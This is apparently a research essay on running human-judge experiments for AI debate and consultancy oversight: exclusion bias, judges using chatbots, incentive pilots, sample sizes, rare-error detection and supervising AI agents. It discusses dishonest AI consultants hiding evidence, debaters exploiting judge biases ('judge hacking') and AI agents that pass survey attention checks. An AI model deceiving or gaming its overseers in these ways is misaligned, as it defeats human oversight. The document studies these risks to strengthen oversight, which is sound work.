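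The judges' accuracy is more worrying. Combined, the results that Liu and colleagues report give an accuracy of about 52%, little better than a coin flip. The rewritten speeches weren't the reason, because accuracy was about the same among the 72 judges who read an unaltered debate. The stories may have been hard, since the researchers chose as the rival suspect the innocent person whom readers of the mystery were most inclined to blame. But an experimenter who saw only that 92% of participants had passed every check might have expected much more accurate verdicts.

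One result suggests that judges' attention may have faded. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, as might happen if people read the first speeches most closely. But there were only four stories, two with each speaking order, so the difference could come from the stories themselves.

Noticing the manipulation may have helped a little. The 88 judges who correctly said which side was using the manipulative style had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, judges answered this question after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it.

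### How exclusions can bias a comparison

Excluding careless judges can distort the comparison between debate and consultancy if one is more tiring than the other. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns 100 people to each, and both groups have 60 strong readers and 40 weaker ones. Under either procedure, the strong readers are right 90% of the time, and the weaker readers are right 60% of the time if they read everything. But debate is more tiring, so half of the weaker readers in that group start skimming and are right only 50% of the time.

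| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong readers, 90% right | 60 | 60 |
| Weaker readers who read everything, 60% right | 20 | 40 |
| Weaker readers who skim, 50% right | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy of everyone assigned | 76% | 78% |
| Accuracy after excluding skimmers | 82.5% | 78% |

With everyone included, debate is two points worse, which is accurate, since it tires some people. After the exclusions it looks 4.5 points better, although it helped no one in this example, because the experimenter removed 20 weaker readers from one group and kept similar people in the other.

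Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but excluding people based on what happens afterwards can undo this. A larger experiment doesn't help, because it would lose the same kinds of people. People who give up partway through cause the same problem. The detective study had 400 completed submissions, but another 46 people withdrew and two ran out of time.

The exclusions in that study could have exaggerated the effect but not reversed it. The plan was for 160 judges to see a debate in which the first speaker's side had been rewritten and 160 to see one in which the second speaker's had, and 148 and 149 of them remained. Of these 297 judges, 174 (58.6%) chose the rewritten side. If all 23 missing judges had chosen the other side, the share would have been 54.4%, which is still a majority but might be due to chance.

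This calculation is worth doing because the researchers had some freedom in choosing the rule. Their preregistered plan was to exclude people who failed a comprehension or attention check, but it did not specify the checks. The speed limit, which accounts for 29 of the 31 exclusions, was not in the plan. Liu and colleagues disclose this, and they based the limit on published reading speeds. Still, an experimenter who can choose between 350, 400 and 450 words a minute after seeing the results can choose the limit that produces the most favorable result.

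It is safest to do most of the filtering before assignment, using the same practice debate for everyone. For any later exclusions, the experimenter should fix the rule in advance, report how many people it removed from each group, and give the results with and without them. If the results differ, those that include everyone are the better estimate of what happens when people are assigned to debate.

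### Judges who ask an AI

All of these checks work only if the person who passes them is also the one judging. A judge can now paste the debate into a chatbot and copy its answer, or have an AI agent complete the whole study. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. It followed instructions, solved logic puzzles and handled questions designed to expose machines. Small, freely available models can also pass attention checks. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, ran three of them through a test survey 600 times, and they passed the checks built into its pages every time.

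Judges who use chatbots are a particularly serious problem for debate experiments. A chatbot can easily notice an argument that belongs to another question, say what went missing in a detective story, or write a sensible explanation of a verdict. Its answers would look like a careful judge's, and the experimenter would be measuring how well AI systems judge debates. A chatbot that can search the web may also find the story meant to be hidden from the judge, since many of the science-fiction stories in QuALITY are free online.

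How often participants use AI depends heavily on where the experimenter recruits them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They suspected participants of using AI if they admitted it or repeatedly copied and pasted text in a way that suggested it. By this measure, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk had used AI. All of them had approval ratings above 98%, the standard Parrish and colleagues set for their Mechanical Turk judges, so a high rating no longer gives much protection against AI use.

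Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and their groups had only about 50 people each, but these limitations probably do not account for such a large gap. Their data come from before AI agents that can operate a web browser were widely available, so their finding no participant using one is weak evidence about what participants do now.

Suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with just over six for everyone else, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. A speed limit like the one in the detective study would therefore miss them. Only 67% of them answered a comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though all the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. The researchers think these people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. If so, simple checks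 still catch some chatbot users, but only because they don't bother to use the chatbot for those questions.

Researchers disagree about how much to worry about AI respondents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply to Westwood that the threat is overstated and that several different risks have been treated as one. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found this infiltration was not yet happening. Both groups include people who work for Prolific or have advised it, so they have an interest in the answer. Westwood's experiment shows what an AI respondent can do but doesn't measure how many there are, and the two sides may agree more than they seem to.

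People can also cheat without AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found people trading tips on getting into paid surveys and selling Mechanical Turk worker accounts. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English. In Xu and Malkin's survey, none of the Prolific participants had closely related internet addresses, but 41% of those on Mechanical Turk did, which may mean that some of them were working together.

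### What platforms and researchers do about it

Some checks use tasks that people still do more easily than machines. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a benchmark by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. If 5% of an experiment's participants were agents, excluding everyone who failed such a check would reduce the agents' share to about 1%. The check will probably become less effective as agents get better at watching video, and it doesn't detect a judge who watches the clip and then asks a chatbot for the verdict. Prolific also runs its own tools for spotting AI agents, and Çelebi and colleagues found that almost none of its respondents connected from server addresses typical of agents.

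Software that examines the wording of answers is less promising. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily recognise undisguised text pasted from a chatbot, but do little better than chance when an AI agent plays a consistent person throughout a survey. Patterns in the agent's behaviour across the whole survey still help to identify it, though someone who knows about a particular pattern can instruct the agent to avoid it.

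Experimenters can also record what judges do in the browser. Zhu and colleagues logged every time a student switched tabs, minimised the window or tried to copy text, and ended the session automatically after three serious violations. Seven of the 19 students broke at least one rule, although all of them had passed the attention check. Some of these violations may have been accidental, such as clicking on another window. Xu and Malkin found that tab-switching alone was a poor guide to AI use, because many honest people switch tabs and some suspected AI users don't. Browser logs also can't detect a judge photographing the screen with a phone.

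Copying and pasting was more informative in their survey, but it can only be detected when participants have something to write. A debate judge who only clicks on an answer may leave no trace of having used a chatbot. This is a good reason to ask judges for a written explanation and record whether they typed or pasted it.

Blocking copy and paste didn't work well when Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk. Of the responses, 29% were useless, such as "yes" to an open question, and 14% had no keystroke data, perhaps because participants had switched off the tracking.

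Asking people not to use AI is free and may reduce its use. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin suspected none of the 50 participants who received this request of using AI, compared with 4 of the 50 who did not receive it. The difference is too small to rule out chance. Asking people afterwards whether they used AI was less useful on Prolific, where every participant said no, including those the researchers suspected. On Mechanical Turk, 39% said yes after a promise that it wouldn't affect their pay.

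Excluding suspected AI users can bias a comparison in the same way as excluding skimmers. If consultancy judges have to type questions to the consultant and debate judges don't, the experimenter has more chances to catch a consultancy judge pasting text. Both groups therefore need to do the same amount of writing, or the experimenter should check for AI use only in the parts of the task that both groups share.

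An experimenter who suspects that many judges are getting help could have a random sample of them work under supervision, in a laboratory or on a video call. If the unsupervised judges are much more accurate than the supervised ones, some of them are probably getting help.

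## Testing a pay scheme in a pilot

Checks can remove judges who don't read, but they can't show whether a different pay scheme would have led more judges to read. To find that out, an experimenter has to pay similar judges in different ways and compare the results.

In a simple pilot, the experimenter would recruit all judges at the same advertised rate, then randomly assign half to a flat $5 per verdict and half to $3.40 per verdict plus $2 for each correct one. Under the bonus scheme, judges who are right 80% of the time would also average $5 per verdict, while those who guess would average $4.40. Each judge would stay on one pay scheme and judge ten debates and ten consultancies in random order. The experimenter would pay the bonuses at the end.

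Equal expected earnings matter because extra money can improve work even with no conditions attached, as Ho and colleagues found with proofreaders. Jain and colleagues offered fact-checkers a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings with 80% accuracy. Qualifying in a one-hour session doubled a rater's pay, so any improvement could have come from the higher pay or from its link to accuracy. In the $5 pilot, both groups have the same expected pay, and only the link to accuracy differs. If accuracy is well above or below 80%, the experimenter can top up the lower-paid group afterwards.

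The experimenter also has to check that judges know how they are paid. Recchia and colleagues asked all participants what would happen if their method of checking answers worked well, and the correct reply depended on whether the participant had been told about the bonus. Such checks seem to be rare. Only 5 of the 97 papers that Kaur and colleagues reviewed discussed how the researchers had explained the incentives to participants.

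### Why the gap matters most

A bonus that raised accuracy by five points in both debate and consultancy would be useful to know about, but it would leave the case for debate unchanged. If the bonus helped only consultancy judges, some of debate's apparent advantage would have come from low effort in consultancy. The most important result of the pilot is therefore

(debate accuracy − consultancy accuracy, with the bonus) − (debate accuracy − consultancy accuracy, with flat pay).

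Suppose judges on flat pay are right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and judges with the bonus are right in 84% and 79%. The bonus has then halved the advantage of debate, from 10 points to 5. Statisticians call this change of −5 points an interaction.

The closest real example is from Jain and colleagues, although they compared kinds of AI help rather than debate and consultancy. Seeing search results and quotations found by an AI raised fact-checkers' accuracy by 6.0 points (to 73.3%) without a bonus and by 3.5 points (to 72.4%) with one. Only the gain without a bonus was statistically significant, and they conclude that the bonus reduced the benefit of the AI's help.

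That conclusion is too strong. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns against inferring an interaction just because one effect is significant and the other isn't. The published standard errors imply that the drop in the benefit is less than one standard error. The raters who had both the bonus and the AI's help also worked a week later than the others. A debate pilot should run all its groups at the same time.

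### How many verdicts it takes

Suppose the experimenter only wants to know whether a bonus raises accuracy in debate from *p*₁ to *p*₂. The number of independent verdicts needed on each pay scheme is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a rise from 80% to 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 verdicts per scheme. For an interaction, the same calculation adds the variances of all four groups.

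| What the experiment should detect | Groups | Verdicts per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bonus raises accuracy in debate from 80% to 85% | 2 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Debate is more accurate than consultancy, 84% to 74% | 2 | 260 | 510 |
| A bonus closes that gap by raising consultancy to 84% | 4 | 470 | 1,870 |
| A bonus halves that gap by raising consultancy to 79% | 4 | 1,970 | 7,900 |

Detecting that a bonus halves the gap takes about 15 times as many verdicts as detecting the gap. This is close to the rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). When both are estimated from the same data, an interaction, such as the bonus's effect on the gap, has twice the standard error of a main effect, such as the average gap. If the interaction is also half as large, detecting it takes four times the precision, and therefore 16 times the data. *Guidance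 for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, which covers experiments that vary two or more things at once, bases the sample size on whether the aim is to detect an interaction.

These figures assume that every verdict is independent, but verdicts from the same judge tend to be right or wrong together because some judges are better than others. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the standard correction, which is to multiply the sample by

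1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of verdicts per judge and *ρ* is the correlation between verdicts by the same judge. If each judge gives 20 debate verdicts and the correlation is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The 900 verdicts per pay scheme become about 1,760, from 88 judges. With five verdicts per judge, about 1,080 would be enough, but the experimenter would have to recruit and train about 217 people for each scheme.

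A correlation of 0.05 is a reasonable guess. The differences between judges that Michael and colleagues estimated imply a correlation of roughly 0.03 in human debates and 0.09 in human consultancies, but both figures are imprecise because they come from only 19 judges.

The correction matters less for the interaction if every judge does both procedures. The experimenter can subtract each judge's accuracy in consultancy from their accuracy in debate, which cancels out general ability, and then compare the average of these differences under the two pay schemes. Judges who are unusually good at one procedure still add noise. Habits may also carry over between procedures, for instance if judges learn from debates to distrust whoever is speaking.

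Existing debate experiments are far too small to test a pay scheme. Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions over four conditions: 154 human debates, 96 human consultancies, 87 AI debates and 76 AI consultancies. The total is less than half of one 900-verdict group. If half of the 250 sessions with human speakers had carried a bonus, the bonus would have had to change the gap between debate and consultancy by about 30 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Rahman and colleagues had 448 debate sessions, averaging 8.8 per judge. If verdicts from the same judge have a correlation of 0.05, those sessions give only as much information as about 320 independent verdicts.

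The 7,900 verdicts needed to detect a halving of the gap are more than Khan and colleagues collected in their study, and would cost nearly $40,000 at $5 each. A small pilot is better suited to testing whether the bonus changes effort. About 100 judges per pay scheme would be enough to detect an increase of 0.4 standard deviations in average reading time. If each judge saw two debates and two consultancies, the pilot would cost $4,000.

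The experimenter should decide in advance what size of change in the gap would matter and plan the main study to detect it, and shouldn't base the study's size on the accuracy results from such a pilot. The standard error on the change in the gap would be nearly 6 points, so even if the bonus really widened the gap by 5 points, the pilot would show it narrowing about one time in five.

### The ChatBench pilots

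Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran two pilots for *ChatBench*, one without incentives and one with them. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, some on their own and some with the help of a chatbot. The first pilot paid 100 people a flat $5 and covered maths, physics and moral reasoning. The second had 60 people, covered only maths, and added a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer, up to $1.30.

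The researchers compared maths results with and without the bonus for three levels of difficulty, three chatbots and three ways of answering (alone, with the chatbot after a first attempt, or with the chatbot straight away). Mean accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of the 27 comparisons. The overall improvement was about 3 percentage points, and conversations with the chatbot were slightly longer.

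This is weak evidence that the bonus worked. Chang and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the two pilots, so the second group may have been a little better at maths. The 27 comparisons also aren't independent, because each person's answers counted towards more than one of them. A few strong mathematicians in the second pilot could have shifted many comparisons in the same direction. Even if the comparisons had been independent, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 8 would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

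The groups are also too small. Suppose each pilot had 60 people who answered 12 maths questions each and got about 70% right, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person. The standard error on the difference in accuracy between the pilots would be about 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than the improvement.

Participants may also have given the bonus little weight. In the published version of the task, the 10 cents appears in the consent form, but participants then read on later screens that they will be paid regardless of how well they do.

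Chang and colleagues ran the second pilot partly to see whether a bonus would tempt people to cheat. In 66 cases, someone answered wrongly alone and then correctly with the chatbot. The new answer matched the chatbot's in 63 of them, which suggests that people were using the chatbot and not looking answers up elsewhere. A debate pilot needs a similar check, because a bonus gives judges a reason to search for the hidden story. Judges' explanations that mention parts of the story neither debater quoted would be a warning sign.

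### Measuring effort

**Reading time** is the easiest measure to collect. Jain and colleagues found that the bonus slowed raters down by about the same amount with and without AI help, but didn't significantly raise their accuracy. Every form of AI help also slowed them down, presumably because there was more to read. Longer times can mean more material, more care or time away from the task. Jain and colleagues dropped tasks that took over an hour, but a twenty-minute absence would still count as work. Recording whether the debate is the active window helps detect absences, and medians are less distorted by them than averages.

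A judge may request more rounds out of diligence or because the speakers are unhelpful, as they often were in the AI consultancies run by Michael and colleagues. The experimenter should therefore compare the number of rounds between pay schemes within the same procedure, not between debate and consultancy.

**The number of questions** is easy to inflate with requests such as "please say more". In feedback sessions, the judges working for Michael and colleagues had much better ideas, such as asking a consultant to extend a particular quotation, or making up a story in favour of the other answer and challenging the consultant to disprove it. One such question may take more thought than five vague ones, so it makes sense to count only questions about a specific claim or passage. Even this count will rise as judges learn the technique, whatever their pay.

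**The quality of written explanations** comes closest to showing whether a judge followed the argument, but graders who know that the verdict was wrong will probably rate the reasoning lower. They should therefore see neither the answer key nor the judge's pay scheme. Michael and colleagues asked judges to rate the soundness of their own reasoning after showing them the right answer, which invites the same hindsight bias. Graders may also reward length or fluent writing. A stricter test is whether the explanation addresses the losing side's best point, even if that point was made only in a rebuttal.

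Kaur and colleagues recommend asking participants, after both the pilot and the main study, whether the pay was fair and whether it motivated them. Judges may give polite answers to people who are about to pay them, but the replies are still useful, particularly if judges in the bonus group say they never thought about the bonus.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

| What the pilot shows | Likely problem | Change to try |
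|---|---|---|
| Fast verdicts, about 50% right | Guessing pays better by the hour than reading | Fewer tasks per judge, a larger bonus on a lower base, or an hourly wage |
| Slow verdicts, about 50% right | The questions are too hard or the debaters too weak | Better questions or debaters, with the same pay |
| Confidence always at the maximum | Judges think certainty pays, or ignore the scale | Stop paying for confidence and explain the scale with an example |
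| Most sessions end after one round | Another round costs judges more effort than it is worth to them | A compulsory second round, a smaller turn penalty or pay for the extra time |
| More people drop out under one pay scheme | Judges find the terms unfair or confusing | A higher base or a simpler rule |

An experimenter needs a fair number of verdicts from a judge to tell whether that judge is guessing. Flagging everyone with 12 or fewer correct verdicts out of 20 catches 87% of guessers and only 3% of judges whose true accuracy is 80%. But it also catches 23% of judges whose true accuracy is 70%, so the experimenter should look at reading times before concluding that a judge isn't trying.

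Some overconfidence is normal. When judges in Michael and colleagues' study were at least 95% confident in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. If nearly every report is at the maximum, the payment rule is more likely to be the cause, as when Khan and colleagues' judges thought that certainty always earned the best score. Carro and colleagues found that highly confident verdicts were more reliable than the rest, and an experimenter loses that information if everyone claims to be certain.

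Early stopping is harder to interpret, because a judge who stops after one round may already have understood the debate. The experimenter can test this by randomly selecting half of the judges who want to stop and having them read one more round. If their verdicts are clearly more accurate than those of the judges who were allowed to stop, the scheme is letting judges stop too soon.

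## Whether paid crowd judges stand in for real overseers

How well a crowd judge can stand in for an overseer depends on the overseer's job. A company might have its own staff approve an AI system's proposals. It might call in an outside expert, such as a doctor or a security engineer, for cases the staff can't judge. It might also pay raters for verdicts that are used to train the next model. The table shows how these jobs typically compare with judging in an experiment.

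| | Crowd judge | Staff reviewer | Outside expert | Training-data rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a mistake costs them | A small bonus, if anything | Reputation, perhaps the job | Reputation, perhaps a lawsuit | Future work |
| Who asks about it later | Usually nobody | A manager | The client | Staff who check a sample |
| Knowledge of the subject | Little, by design | Some | A lot | Varies |
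| Number of cases | One to a hundred or so | Hundreds or thousands | A few | Often thousands |
| Feedback | Sometimes immediate | Mostly when something goes wrong | Slow, if any | Often only agreement with other raters |
| Share of answers that are wrong | Half | Probably small | Higher, if only hard cases reach them | Depends on the questions |

Crowd judges most resemble the raters, since companies find many raters through similar platforms. But Michael and colleagues envision more skilled raters. They propose recruiting capable judges, training them to state their confidence accurately and giving them continuous feedback. An AI judge would learn to predict these judges' verdicts, and AI debaters would then train against the AI judge.

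If the human judges had a bias, such as favouring longer speeches, the AI judge could learn it and the debaters could learn to exploit it. Researchers call this judge hacking. Most crowd experiments don't reproduce this risk. Carro and colleagues, for example, didn't train their debaters against the judges. They also gave each debater a fixed statement to defend, and note that their results therefore describe the average case, not the worst case.

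### Why crowd results might be too pessimistic

Many mistakes in debate experiments look avoidable, so judges with a real stake in the answer might make fewer of them. The best evidence comes from the two judges in the study by Michael and colleagues who made no mistakes in 36 human debates. Both had co-written the paper, and one later guessed that more careful judges could raise accuracy in such debates from 84% to at least 90%.

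Judges were right in about 129 of the 154 human debates. The two authors judged 36 of these and were right in all of them. The other judges were right in about 93 of 118, or 79%.

The authors' record of 36 debates without a mistake probably wasn't luck, since two judges who were each right 84% of the time would have about a 1 in 500 chance of matching it. But the authors may have been unusually good at weighing arguments, and they also knew the experiment well and had a strong interest in its success. The study can't separate the effects of skill, familiarity and motivation.

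Familiarity may have helped in a way that wouldn't carry over to real oversight. Michael and colleagues asked the debaters how correct the marked answers were, and estimated from their replies that judges could expect at most about 92.5% accuracy. A judge at that level would have a 6% chance of giving 36 correct verdicts in a row. The authors may have been good at guessing which answer the question writer had marked, even when the story left room for doubt, and that skill is no use to an overseer without an answer key.

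Chance probably widened the gap between the top half of the judges, who all reached at least 90%, and the rest. The 19 judges averaged about eight human debates each, and someone who is right 84% of the time has a 25% chance of a perfect score over eight. The rough correlation of 0.03 between verdicts by the same judge, used in the last section, implies that judges' true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 6 points. If an experimenter could identify the better half with certainty, those judges would average about 89%. Keeping the half with the best scores after eight debates would raise accuracy by only about 2 points, because much of the ranking would be due to luck.

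More careful judges might also increase debate's advantage over consultancy. In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Careful reading can't reveal a passage the consultant leaves out, but an opposing debater can quote it. The two authors did better in human debates than in the other conditions, which fits this explanation. If the pattern holds generally, careless judges make debate look less useful than it is.

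Better judges cannot fix every problem, though. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence. It is also hard to keep people motivated. One author has remarked that it was difficult to keep everyone patient and trying their hardest even when they were sitting in the same room.

### More committed judges in a related task

Recchia and colleagues tried to recruit more committed people after their first experiment, in which Prolific participants questioned an AI assistant about its answers. They suspected that some participants had put in little effort and that the median time of seven minutes per question was too short. Telling people about a £6 bonus for a good method of checking had not significantly changed their accuracy, and nobody earned the bonus.

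For the second experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork, all of whom had satisfactorily completed a small version of the task. The freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, on surgery, law and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online while recording their screens. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. The researchers told everyone that the AI was usually but not always right.

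The pay was $17.50 a question, or $840 in total. A second wave of 39 freelancers could also earn $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions, and the researchers explicitly allowed them to spend more than 20 minutes on each.

Average accuracy was about 73% in the first wave and 74% to 75% in the second. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, so a freelancer who accepted all of them would have done about as well without any research. Doing so in the second wave would have earned about $500 in bonuses and saved 16 hours of work. Few people in that wave took the extra time.

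Recchia and colleagues didn't assign people to the two waves at random, and they changed several instructions between waves, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the bonus. Still, the result suggests that commitment and money may not be enough for accurate judging. With $15 at stake, the freelancers became more confident in the AI's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any part of the AI's explanation as support for its conclusion.

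Ten other people answered the same questions using only web searches. They also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers who had seen the AI's answers. This could be partly luck because the group was so small, but it suggests that seeing the AI's answer first can stop capable people from using their ability. If so, hiring better reviewers would help less than expected.

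These freelancers had no opposing debater to point out the AI's mistakes. In the first experiment, the half of the participants who read arguments for both answers were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. This is some reason to expect debate to help where extra research did not.

A small project at New York University used experienced judges on harder material. The five judges couldn't program, but all had worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues. They had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. They questioned AI debaters or a consultant and could search the web. On average they visited fewer than one website per session, but this may not reflect low effort, since one judge worked through the code step by step and others caught the AI contradicting itself.

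The researchers dropped the project after two pilots of 20 sessions each, mainly because the AI models (GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both long superseded) argued too badly for wrong answers. Judges' accuracy is weak evidence about oversight if the debaters can't mislead them, however motivated the judges are.

### Choosing judges by performance

Researchers often exclude weak judges. For their two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues received 144 applications, rated 56 as strong and hired the 32 people with the most relevant experience. They preferred teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. The 16 who did best in the pilot became the judges, so one applicant in nine judged in the main experiment.

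This selection didn't favour either side of the comparison, because the same 16 people judged questions with and without the written arguments. But it may have made the arguments look less useful. Parrish and colleagues ranked the pilot judges by their accuracy after searching the story, and people who are good at finding passages have less need of someone else's argument. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, and careless crowd work is an unlikely explanation because the judges were selected freelancers with money at stake.

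Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, but used a more selected group of judges for debate. They narrowed 650 candidates to 158 and then to 68, who judged consultancies about COVID-19 claims. From those 68 they picked 51 to judge debates, choosing people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a better-than-average sample of the consultancy judges, and they had also had more practice. Judges were right in 70% of debates and 60% of consultancies.

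The selection probably accounts for some of that ten-point gap but not all of it. If everyone judged a similar number of consultancies, the 17 people who were not picked gave about a quarter of the consultancy verdicts. If those 17 did no better than guessing, the other 51 would have been right in about 63% of consultancies, and debate's advantage among them would be about seven points. To explain the whole gap, the 17 would have had to be right only 30% of the time, which is much worse than guessing.

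Before reading any arguments, the selected judges in the debate phase judged 63% of the claims correctly, compared with 61% for the full group in the consultancy phase, so the selected judges knew little more about COVID-19. But they may still have tried harder once the arguments began, since Rahman and colleagues had picked them for engagement. A better check would compare the 51 selected judges' debate verdicts with their own earlier consultancy verdicts, although practice would still favour debate because it always came second.

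Carro and colleagues accepted Prolific participants without testing how well they judged, and debate still improved their accuracy. This suggests that debate can help judges who weren't selected for skill. But each participant judged only one debate, so the study can't tell us how well they would judge after many.

### When wrong answers are rare

Real review may be harder than an experiment because most of the answers in real review are right. Radiologists screening for breast cancer face a similar problem. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, they can expect to find three or four cancers per thousand women screened in North America, whereas half of the images in a standard laboratory search task contain a target. Debate experiments are also split evenly between right and wrong answers.

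Suppose a judge is right in 84% of debates, whichever side is correct. The judge reviews 10,000 answers from an AI system, of which 100 are wrong, and an opposing debater attacks every answer. The judge rejects 84 of the wrong answers, but also 1,584 of the right ones. Only 5% of the rejected answers are wrong, and the judge would have been right 99% of the time by accepting everything.

A sensible judge who knew this would demand a much stronger objection before rejecting an answer, and so would miss more real mistakes. The judge might also start to skim.

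Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured how much professionals miss when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a test case while reading it. The added cases raised the share of women with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a three-hour laboratory session, where half of the cases showed cancer.

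| | Ordinary work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Right on the 100 test cases overall | 75% | about 80% |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, and each of the other eight was found by at least one radiologist. The difference between the two settings was statistically significant for missed cancers but not for false alarms.

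The laboratory differed from ordinary work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains it, because radiologists should care more about patients they believe are real than about an experiment. The result is worrying for debate research because the radiologists did better in the artificial test than in the job it was meant to represent.

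People also miss more targets in simpler tasks when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening experiment in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates for rare targets of 40% or more among untrained people, up to 30% among radiologists, and up to 95% among baggage screeners.

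Most of the usual remedies for missing rare targets have failed. *Individual differences* describes a series of seven experiments in which neither making people respond more slowly nor having them search in pairs helped them find more rare targets. This suggests that reading gates, which also slow people down, may not help either. Only short bursts of common targets, with feedback, improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

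Judging a debate differs from searching an image because the opposing debater is supposed to point out the mistake, so the judge only has to check the objection. But if the AI system is right 99% of the time, the opposing debater makes 99 misguided objections for every sound one, and judges may learn to dismiss them. The radiologists had similar help from software that marked suspicious areas on their images, and they still missed 30% of the cancers.

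An overseer can avoid part of the problem by hiding which answer the AI system prefers. The judge then has no reason to favour either side, even if the system is nearly always right, though hiding the answer doesn't reduce boredom. Recchia and colleagues call this arrangement ideal but expect that real reviewers will often know the system's answer or be able to guess it.

The even split can also affect the comparison with consultancy. A judge who always trusts the consultant scores 50% in the usual experiment, but would score 75% if the consultant were an AI system that defended its own answer and was right three quarters of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges using an oversight method outperformed judges who only heard a modern AI model argue for its own answer.

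Organisations can have several people review the same case, which most debate experiments don't allow. Individual judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were right about 61% of the time. When the researchers combined individual verdicts after the debates, groups were right 62.5% of the time by majority vote and 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy. The modest gain from voting suggests that judges often made the same mistakes, which adding a second reviewer wouldn't fix.

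### Judges who have to answer for their verdicts

No debate experiment seems to have varied whether judges must answer to anyone for their verdicts, though some include mild accountability. Rahman and colleagues required at least 50 characters of written feedback in each round, and the freelancers hired by Recchia and colleagues knew that somebody could watch their screen recordings. One of those freelancers still passed the work to someone else, which the rules allowed.

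An experimenter could test the effect of accountability by telling a random half of the judges that they must defend some of their verdicts to a researcher on a video call. The researcher would pick the verdicts at random and ask about the losing side's best argument. Both groups should be paid at the same rate, including for time on calls. Having to defend verdicts would put judges in a position closer to a staff reviewer's than a larger bonus would, and even the very large bonus in Nairobi improved accuracy on only one kind of problem.

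Accountability can also bias a reviewer's judgment. Recchia and colleagues point out that people who check AI systems for safety may work for an institution that wants a positive result. A reviewer whose manager is waiting to release a product has a lot at stake, but may be penalized less for a mistaken approval than for a mistaken delay. Crowd judges are free of this pressure because nobody minds which answer they choose, so in that respect an experiment may show people at their most impartial.

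### People who check AI agents

Some recent studies have looked at people supervising AI agents that carry out tasks such as writing software or using websites. This is closer to a staff reviewer's job than judging a debate about a science-fiction story. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the agent made some obvious mistakes and some silent defects that participants had to notice for themselves. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between.

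These numbers are small, and the study describes the pattern as suggestive. If it is real, people's suspicion fades after a single good result, and a reviewer who sees hundreds of good results in a row would have little suspicion left. Participants were often confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's outcome didn't correct this. Those who caught defects tended to take longer, which could be because extra time helps or because people slow down once they notice something odd.

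*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a record of an agent's actions. With the existing display, participants missed small but important errors. A redesign that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. A company that measured its reviewers by speed and confidence would therefore have overestimated the benefit of the new display.

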